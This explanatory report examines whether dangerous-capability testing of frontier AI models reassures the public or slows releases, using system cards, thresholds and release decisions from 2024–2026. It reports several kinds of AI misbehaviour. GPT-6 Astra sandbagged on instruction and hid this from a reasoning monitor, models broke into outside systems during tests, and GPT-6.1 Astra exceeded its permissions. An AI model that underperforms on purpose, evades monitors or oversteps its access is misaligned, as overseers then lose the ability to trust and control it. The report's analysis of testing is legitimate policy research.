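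So a dangerous capability test would probably weaken demand for rules mainly by making AI itself seem less dangerous. The evidence is correlational, and fear of AI may cause distrust of the companies as easily as the reverse. But it suggests that experiments on testing should measure beliefs about danger as well as opinions of the developer.

Experiments with labels show that a favourable description may have little effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either trustworthy or reliable AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made people think the technology was easier to use and more benevolent, but did not significantly change their judgements of three specific scenarios.

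Unfavourable labels have small effects too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Compared with no label, a label disclosing the flattery lowered trust in the system's morality by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. The label had limited effect on how much the system's advice swayed people. People who trust a product less may also not want a law to regulate it.

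### A pledge cannot fail, but a test can

Participants in the environmental experiments learned about promises and programmes, which are nearly always good news for the company, whereas a capability test can show that a model would help someone attack a power grid. Malhotra suggests that outside bodies should audit companies and publish their findings, as a remedy for empty industry-wide programmes. AI testing is both a voluntary programme and an audit, so it might make people complacent or alert them to risks.

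The nearest evidence on bad news is a Swiss experiment reported in *Greenwashing and Public Demand for Government Regulation*, with 2,112 people representative of the country's voters. Accusing firms of greenwashing made participants think self-regulation was less effective, but changed their views on policy only modestly. A failed capability test may have a larger effect, since the accusation concerned the firms' honesty rather than a new danger. Lundgren and Tallberg note that attitudes to nuclear regulation have been highly sensitive to perceived risk and prominent events, and an alarming test result could affect opinion more like a reactor accident than a greenwashing accusation.

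The environmental evidence suggests that voluntary restraint by AI developers could plausibly reassure the public a little, but probably not a lot. Most American developers take part, and Malhotra and colleagues found that industry-wide participation matters a great deal to this effect. Bad test results and publicity about the danger work against reassurance, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

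### The experiment that would settle it

A good experiment would randomly assign people to read different accounts of the same new AI model. Six groups would cover the main possibilities:

- people who read that no company tests for dangerous capabilities
- people who read nothing about testing
- people who read that all the leading companies test, without any results
- people who read that the model passed
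- people who read that it failed and the company held it back
- people who read that it failed and the company released it anyway

Many people may assume that companies already test, so a group that reads nothing is not enough as a baseline. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) drew a similar distinction in an experiment on AI systems that might have feelings. Some participants heard that safeguards existed, some heard that there were none, and some heard nothing about them.

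All participants would then say how strongly they supported a specific strict rule, such as a licence required before a company releases a frontier model, how dangerous they thought such models were, and whether a licence could work. To test whether participants would act on their stated support, researchers would offer them the chance to sign a petition or give part of their payment to a campaign. Further versions could vary how many companies took part and whether the company, an outside organisation or the government did the testing.

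The net effect would depend on how often each result occurs. Suppose a pass lowered support for the licence by 2 points, a failure raised it by 10, and 84% of models passed, as in the earlier example of the regulator. The two effects would nearly cancel. If only half the passes reached the news but all the failures did, support would rise by about 0.8 points on average. An experiment that told people only about passes would detect the fall in support but miss the rise caused by failures, so it could not estimate the net effect.

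Such a study would also have to be large. If answers varied as much as they did in the Walmart experiment, it would need roughly 1,700 people in each group, or about 10,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. That is feasible with the public, but Congress has only 535 members. Even if all of them took part, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. State legislators are the best available group of legislators for such a study, because there are more than 7,000 of them and some have had to vote on AI bills.

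## Whether published test reports justify the releases they accompany

Most officials see only the developer's account of a capability test. Readers of a system card can check whether the developer said beforehand which result would have stopped the release, and whether the results support the card's conclusion. A model may be safe even if its report is poor, but nobody outside the company can tell that from the report.

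### Scores without an explanation

In June 2025 an independent reviewer examined test reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that most did not support the companies' claims about biological weapons and hacking. The companies published scores, many of them high, and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

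OpenAI gave its model o3 four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI described the first as nearly saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and so still below its High threshold. Those scores are equally consistent with a model just below the threshold and one above it, and OpenAI did not say what score would have led it to a different conclusion.

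OpenAI also gave no cut-offs for its hacking tests. It ruled out dangerous ability partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. Deep Research, an agent built on o3, solved 70% of them without using the internet, and OpenAI did not say what success rate would be sufficient. Its second reason was that its models could not get through realistic network exercises unless testers handed them the solution code.

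Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human scores to compare them with. The model's hacking scores were low enough to make the company's conclusion believable, though the company stated no threshold. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network hacking challenges, where an earlier model had solved none. On three larger simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than that earlier model, which had already passed two of the three.

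A company may be right to discount a model's test score even when it is higher than the experts'. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, Anthropic argues that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes a user with a lot of expertise. The laboratory trial that found no significant benefit for people using a model is consistent with this. But if beating experts is not evidence of danger, the company has to say what would be, which companies mostly failed to do in 2025.

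The reviewer also doubted that test results had much effect on safeguards, training or release, and did not see that they did much to inform governments. The reviewer expected this partly because the safety policies were vague, but had not established it for particular releases. A poorly written report does not show that the company made its decision carelessly.

### Before and after safeguards

A test score means little unless the reader knows whether the tested model had safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has the knowledge. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test a model both before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing its refusals,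 and the second shows how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

They found that companies rarely reported results for a model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not say how often it still refused, and published no results for the version with safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on, although customers could remove them by retraining the model on data they chose. Meta said publicly only that its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", without specifying which version it had tested. DeepSeek reported no safety tests.

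A small demonstration in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the same work, shows that a report on knowledge alone can miss differences in risk between models. GPT-4o and o1 each correctly answered 70–75% of a set of questions on potentially dangerous chemistry. When Bowen and colleagues rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

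By 2026 the two companies with the most detailed reports had closed much of this gap. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Fable 5 has the extra safeguards, and Anthropic states which one it used in each test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from a "helpful-only" version, which has not learned to refuse, as well as tests of how well the ordinary version resists manipulation. OpenAI also gave the helpful-only version to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and switched off its filters for SecureBio's capability tests. In the 2025 survey, outside evaluators mostly had access only to the safeguarded models.

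### What a low score can prove

Even a complete report cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that this limit is fundamental, because a test establishes a minimum level of ability but not a maximum.

Their main example is a test of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. Another team then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

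The companies' own tests show similar differences. On a subset of AI research tasks, one version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and its successor scored 0.24. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older version, so the gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. Google DeepMind raised its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

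Barnett and Thiergart do not conclude that testing is useless. To judge whether people could misuse a model, testers need to find only what an attacker could get out of it, not everything it can do. The developer has an advantage because it can use a version that never refuses and train it further on dangerous tasks, while the attacker faces refusals and filters. In principle, a thorough search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that an attacker couldn't misuse the model, although they think current tests fall well short of this. The developer loses its advantage if somebody steals the weights.

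They are more pessimistic about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no tester thought to look for or fail a test on purpose. OpenAI tested deliberate failure by instructing Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The monitor had caught nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not hide its reasoning when told only that someone was monitoring it, so the experiment shows that it can do so but not that it tends to. Still, OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

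Companies also use tests to justify training the next, stronger model. They look for milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and continue if they find none. This works only if the milder abilities do appear first, and early enough to leave time for testing before the dangerous ones emerge. Barnett and Thiergart see no good evidence for either assumption.

A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposes that regulators require developers to write down such assumptions and defend them to outside experts. A developer would have to explain why it thinks it has considered every important route to harm, why a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task, and why its testers brought out the model's full capabilities. If the answers were inadequate, development would stop. This standard is very demanding, since Barnett and Thiergart believe nobody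 can currently justify several of these assumptions. A regulator could require the disclosure without requiring development to stop, and readers of a test report would at least know which assumptions a reassuring conclusion depended on.

### Choosing among snapshots

Developers test a model repeatedly during training, using saved copies called snapshots. A critic of Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 argued that this weakens the final result. If a company runs the same tests on each snapshot, uses the results to guide training, and releases the model once most tests come out well, the released model is bound to pass. It may have learned to behave well only in the situations tested. Or it may just be the first snapshot to pass, like the company in the earlier example that tries three times and reports one pass.

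Anthropic staff who had worked on the report replied that they had not done this. They had changed their tests along the way, had not trained the model hard against them, and had given less weight to tests whose results had already influenced training. They added that early snapshots of the model could help, because a model hiding bad intentions would probably have slipped up at some stage. One of them conceded that a company could still keep adjusting a model until its best testers no longer found anything, which would bring back much of the problem.

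They also said that these tests of Claude's behaviour were never meant to prove the model safe, and that Anthropic released Claude because it judged the model not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, given the protections against misuse. One author felt nervous while writing the assessment and thought it reasonable for readers to feel nervous too. This is some evidence against the view that companies write these reports only to reassure.

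The selection argument applies mainly to tests of how a model behaves. It is weaker against dangerous capability tests, because companies train models to be more capable and have little reason to pick the snapshot that is worst at virology. Testing several versions can even make the estimate more cautious, as when OpenAI tested two versions of Astra on a protein task and put the higher score in its results table.

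A different problem arises when the tested version is not the released one. Anthropic's outside experts and human trials mostly used an early version of Mythos 5 that did not refuse requests. Anthropic expected this version to be about as capable as the finished model in the relevant areas, but did not compare the two directly.

### What the 2026 reports added

The Astra report includes much of what OpenAI's account of o3 lacked. OpenAI gives a threshold and a score for each biology test. Four tests apply to the High level, which concerns novices, and four to the Critical level, which concerns experts. In the table, the High scores count refusals as correct answers. Where OpenAI reports Critical scores for both Astra and its helpful-only version, the table shows the better one.

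| Test | Level | Threshold | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | High | 54% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | High | 80% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| Assembly of modified virus shells | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
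| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI treated Astra as High because it crossed three of the first four thresholds. That conclusion follows from the scores, and OpenAI chose the more cautious way of calculating them. On the test of hands-on knowledge, Astra's unadjusted score of 63.3% was below the threshold, and it crossed only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

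The finding that Astra is not Critical in biology is weaker, because it depends on low scores, and OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newest tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It describes these thresholds as preliminary and expects to revise them. The report gives them alongside the scores, so a reader cannot confirm that OpenAI set them before it had the scores. Crossing a threshold obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, so no score in the table would by itself have stopped the release.

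Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 against the two levels its policy sets for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models.

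The best evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one, and the graders estimated that such plans would normally take 40 to 95 working days. However, expert testers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced a truly new idea and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic also had no way to check before launch whether the model's biological designs would work.

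A reader can follow this argument and disagree with it, which was hardly possible with the o3 report. But Anthropic does not say what evidence would have changed its conclusion. It had set benchmarks of "notable capability" for two automated tests relevant to CB-2, and Mythos 5 exceeded at least one benchmark on each.

Anthropic had also recently changed the CB-2 threshold. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's May 2026 report, the threshold had previously covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", and the new wording is strictly harder to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the report. Within two weeks, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which seems to put the model over the old threshold and under the new one.

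For some dangers, developers no longer base their conclusions on test scores. Recent Claude models beat the best human scores on many of Anthropic's AI research tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on these tests to judge whether a model could automate that research. It relies instead on its staff's experience of working with the model, a published index of capabilities, and unpublished internal measures of research speed. It does give examples from 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, including 41 in which the model presented an unchecked guess as fact. METR's outside tests were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, but outsiders can check this reasoning less fully than they could check a score.

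Anthropic also clears some models by comparing them with earlier ones. In its 2026 reports for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, it says each new model is no more capable overall than one it has already assessed. This saves work and is sensible if the earlier assessment was right, but any mistake in that assessment carries over. The commentator thezvi had already argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model, but that its process was "breaking down" and might not get the right answer for Opus 5.

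### From "no danger found" to "threshold reached"

The conclusions of these reports have changed a great deal. OpenAI published its first safety policy in December 2023, when, by its own later account, models were still far from the capabilities the policy covered. Meta found no meaningful uplift in 2024. By mid-2025, OpenAI said its models were about to reach its High level in biology, and Anthropic said Claude Opus 4 might already have dangerous biological capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest capability level for hacking. OpenAI decided a few weeks later that Astra had reached that level.

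OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra got full marks on one public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra found and exploited two unreported flaws during that test. On another internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. None of these tests has a score that marks the Critical level, so OpenAI reached its conclusion by judgement, as it had with o3. This time the judgement obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, so readers have less reason to suspect it of understating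 the danger.

Critics say capability testing places the burden of proof on everyone except the developer. Anthropic has accepted that burden for CB-1 but not for CB-2. It says it would apply the CB-1 classification to a model as strong as Mythos 5 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the criticism that test reports only reassure. A company that wanted only to reassure would have little reason to announce that its new model could attack well-defended systems on its own. It might hope to impress customers, but it would also give legislators a quotable reason to act.

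The reports still contain reassurance, but much of it is now about safeguards. Once a company accepts that a model is dangerous, it has to show that its protections are good enough to allow a release, and Anthropic says it may then go into less detail about whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic describes breaking Fable 5's protections against hacking as extremely difficult, though not impossible. It also thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It rates the overall catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model", and legislators could cite that rating on either side of a debate.

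## When test results changed a company's release

In at least six cases by the end of 2026, a company changed what it released, to whom, or when after a worrying result from testing a model or its safeguards. These cases disprove the broad claim that testing has never blocked, postponed or constrained a release. The ControlAI adviser makes a narrower claim, that no company has ever had to hold back a model because of an outside test.

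The adviser's narrower claim holds up better. The companies made all six decisions themselves, and no outside evaluator had the power to force them. (A US government order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 is a separate matter.)

A company gives up much less by adding a filter and launching on schedule than by cancelling the launch, so the table separates added safeguards, restricted access, delay and cancellation. The last row lists a postponement of training that news reports often mistake for a delayed release.

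| Model and date | Test finding | What changed | For how long | Commercial cost | Did the finding cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Might help novices make biological weapons | Added safeguards | No announced delay | Not disclosed | Probably, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Might help novices make biological weapons | Added safeguards | No announced delay | Not disclosed | Probably, as a precaution |
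| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | Restricted access | Two months from the announcement; four by Anthropic's count | Part of a lead of several months, by Anthropic's account | Probably |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical level in hacking | Internal work paused, then restricted access | Weeks for the pauses; hacking limits continued after launch | Not disclosed | Partly; an accident during testing also mattered |
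| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | October release shelved | Open-ended | A lost launch | Apparently, but this was a test of behaviour |
| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Misuse filters below standard | General release delayed | Until the filters improve | "Costly", with no figure | Yes, but this was a test of safeguards |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | None given | Start of training delayed | At least six weeks | Part of its lead, by Anthropic's account | No specific finding |

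The list is incomplete because it would leave out a company that quietly fixed a problem before launch, or one that found a problem and launched anyway.

### Safeguards without a delay

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. NBC New York's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk* reported that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold and was acting as a precaution. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use Opus 4 to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

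Claude Sonnet 4 came out on the same day without the tighter controls. A company worried only about its reputation would have had reason to apply them to both models, so the difference suggests that Anthropic's assessment of the models' capabilities mattered. But Anthropic might have guessed, without any tests, that its strongest model was more dangerous.

OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Neither company announced a delay. They may have built the safeguards in advance, in which case testing changed the product without changing its release date.

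Anthropic had also dropped a promise that could have delayed Opus 4. In 2023 it promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy in force when Opus 4 launched, updated only days earlier, did not fully define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy still lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had originally promised. Writing them might have taken only a few weeks, but the promise was one of the few in any policy that made a release depend on completing unfinished work.

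### Testing against a launch date

Over the same period, several companies faced criticism for rushing their tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI employees had felt pressure to finish safety tests of GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months with OpenAI's models now had days. OpenAI attributed the change partly to more efficient, automated testing. Researchers and other experts told CNBC, in the report carried by NBC New York, that commercial pressure was leading companies to take shortcuts and skip rigorous testing.

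Some safety reports came out after the models they described. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short equivalent of a system card, only weeks later. Nobody outside the company could therefore use the report to object before the release. The delay does not prove that Google skipped any tests, since a company may finish its tests on time and write them up late.

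If the launch date determines how long testers have, testing is unlikely to delay the launch, and shorter testing is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Reports of shortened testing are the best evidence in the release record that testing mainly reassured regulators and eased releases, although much of this evidence comes from people speaking anonymously about a few models. The reports also date from before companies concluded that their models had reached the higher capability thresholds, so testing may have had little effect on release dates in 2024 because there were few dangerous abilities to find.

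### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the main promise in its frontier safety policy. Since 2023 it had pledged not to train any model before it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, the new version commits the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts.

The old pledge was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned in it that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Still, while the pledge stood, critics could quote it and ask what had changed if Anthropic abandoned it. Under the new version, Anthropic can train a model without adequate safeguards and still comply, as long as its competitors are no more careful.

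OpenAI was rewriting its policy too. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported that most of the existing policy dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. A company that has learned more about the dangers has good reason to update its rules, but it also has an incentive to loosen them when a model comes close to a threshold. Outsiders can seldom tell which reason is behind a particular change.

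These revisions make a company's frontier safety policy poor evidence of what the company will do. A company can also be more cautious than its policy suggests. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, but says that in the same month it began holding back the strongest model it had ever trained.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, through Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi writes that general access would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Glasswing was meant to give the people who maintain important software time to fix those flaws first.

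In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 from the public, mainly because it did not know what effect large amounts of machine-written text would have. The model turned out to be harmless. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, by contrast, it could point to specific flaws that the model had found.

Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become another way to advertise "most powerful", and whether talk of danger was hiding a shortage of the computing power needed to serve the public. On the first suspicion, Thezvi argued that Anthropic had found many real bugs and won the cooperation of the world's largest technology and security firms, so a bluff would quickly have backfired. That is good evidence that the danger was real, but it doesn't show that danger was the only reason for the restriction, because a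 company short of computing power might have limited access anyway.

Anthropic might also have noticed the danger without dedicated hacking tests, because every AI company measures how well its models write code, and finding flaws in software is a closely related skill. But Anthropic would probably have understood the danger later and less precisely, perhaps after customers had the model.

How long Anthropic held Mythos back depends on when the hold began. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it lasted four months. He was defending the company in October 2026 against a critic who accused it of racing to build superintelligence. He counted from February to June, when the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards.

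Accounts of his post differ on what happened in February. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report, says Anthropic had a trained model that month. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian report, says Anthropic had planned to release the model then. If the Russian report is right, the finding delayed the release by the full four months. If Anthropic had only just finished training, ordinary testing and preparation would have taken some of that time, and the finding added a shorter delay.

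Either way, it is the longest completed delay in the table. Amodei said Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead because of it.

An unauthorised group got around the restriction and gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic. Limiting a model to 50 organisations reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but outsiders could still gain access through those organisations' employees or passwords.

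### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI said on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level in hacking. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls. On August 18 it disclosed that it had also paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

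Only the first of these steps followed directly from a finding about capability. The training pause came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Testing did slow OpenAI down, but largely because a test went wrong, which was not what defenders of testing had in mind. Without hacking tests, this accident would presumably not have happened.

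According to Axios, Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Yet Anthropic had to interrupt some of its own work that summer. Its prospectus for selling shares to the public described tests in which four of its models had reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic then suspended some of its hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments.

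OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group can use the model's full hacking abilities.

News broke on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among the year's safety incidents and says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

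This is the clearest cancellation on record, but it only partly supports the friction account, because the tests measured how the model behaved rather than what it was capable of. The two are related, since a model that exceeds its permissions is much more worrying if it can also break into well-defended networks. But tests for dangerous capabilities alone would have shown that GPT-6.1 was at least about as powerful as Astra, which the company had already decided to sell.

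### Does restricted access slow a release down?

Restricted access seems to hinder a release compared with a normal launch, but it lets the company release sooner if it would otherwise have kept the model entirely to itself until the safeguards were ready.

For Mythos Preview, both comparisons are plausible. The restriction kept the public out for two months if Anthropic would otherwise have opened the model to everyone in April, but it let about 50 organisations in two months early if Anthropic would otherwise have waited until June. Many of those organisations defend software professionally, so their early access may have made everyone else safer. Amodei says the delay gave companies time to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities. Such a head start is most useful when rivals are a few months behind, because attackers will soon have a similar model from another developer.

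The case that testing hindered release is weaker for Astra. Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical level and the model's first release to customers, and ordinary subscribers were due to get it a few days later. A stricter policy than OpenAI's might have barred any release until an outsider had checked the safeguards. OpenAI instead separated Astra's hacking abilities from the rest of the product, which let it sell nearly all of the product almost at once.

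That separation is still a real constraint, since customers who want the full hacking abilities cannot buy them. But it also means the company loses much less business when it finds a dangerous capability, which makes it easier to report the finding honestly. Without the option of restricted access, OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to decide that Astra was just below the threshold.

So the Mythos restriction seems to have mostly slowed the model's release, while Astra's seems to have mostly let OpenAI release a dangerous model quickly with its worst uses blocked. One sign of this difference is that Mythos-class models, by Amodei's account, reached the public when their safeguards were ready, whereas OpenAI announced Astra's wider release at the same time as its limited one.

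### Two decisions at Anthropic

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an essay disclosing several delays, and press reports soon ran two of them together.

The first is a hold on releases. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He did not say which models were affected or give an end date. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. METR has long argued that a model can be dangerous before any customer sees it, and this limit on internal use is one of the few known cases of a company acting on that concern.

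In the second decision, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

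CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) combined the two into a six-week delay of a release, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported them separately. The distinction matters because only the release hold followed from a test result. The hold is good evidence for the friction account, although the failure was in a safeguard. Capability tests contributed indirectly, because the company would have had no reason to demand better filters unless it thought its models had become more dangerous.

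The pretraining delay is weak evidence about the effect of testing. No particular finding prompted it, and it postponed a model that did not yet exist. Years of capability tests may have persuaded Anthropic that its weights were worth stealing, but a company could also conclude that from its models' commercial value.

Anthropic changed more than the release date. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

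Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. He calls the wait an experiment. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself will decide which work counts as safety research.

### The sceptics' reply

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay happened. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see training start in January, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

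Anthropic also kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches concludes that the models that earn money came out on time, and that the delays mostly affected a training run the public could not see.

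The training delay has some independent support. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, made public on October 26, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. No comparable filing is known to cover the release hold. Outsiders could still test that claim by watching whether Anthropic goes several months without a more capable public model while its rivals release theirs.

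The sceptics also argue that investors did not treat the delays as a cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The shares had already risen about 7% that morning, though traders may have been buying ahead of the funds.

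Index buying aside, investors had known about the training delay for five weeks, so the price should already have reflected it. The release hold was newer, and a rise of that size hardly suggests that investors expected the hold to be expensive. They may also have thought a reputation for caution would win customers or friendlier treatment from legislators, in which case the hold could have been both real and profitable.

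### What waiting costs

Anthropic's revenue figures suggest that delaying a model's release is expensive. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a model earns most of its money in its first 26 weeks, a six-week delay equals nearly a quarter of that period. The company wouldn't lose all of that revenue, because the model would still have its 26 weeks after release. It would lose the most if a competitor released a better model during the delay.

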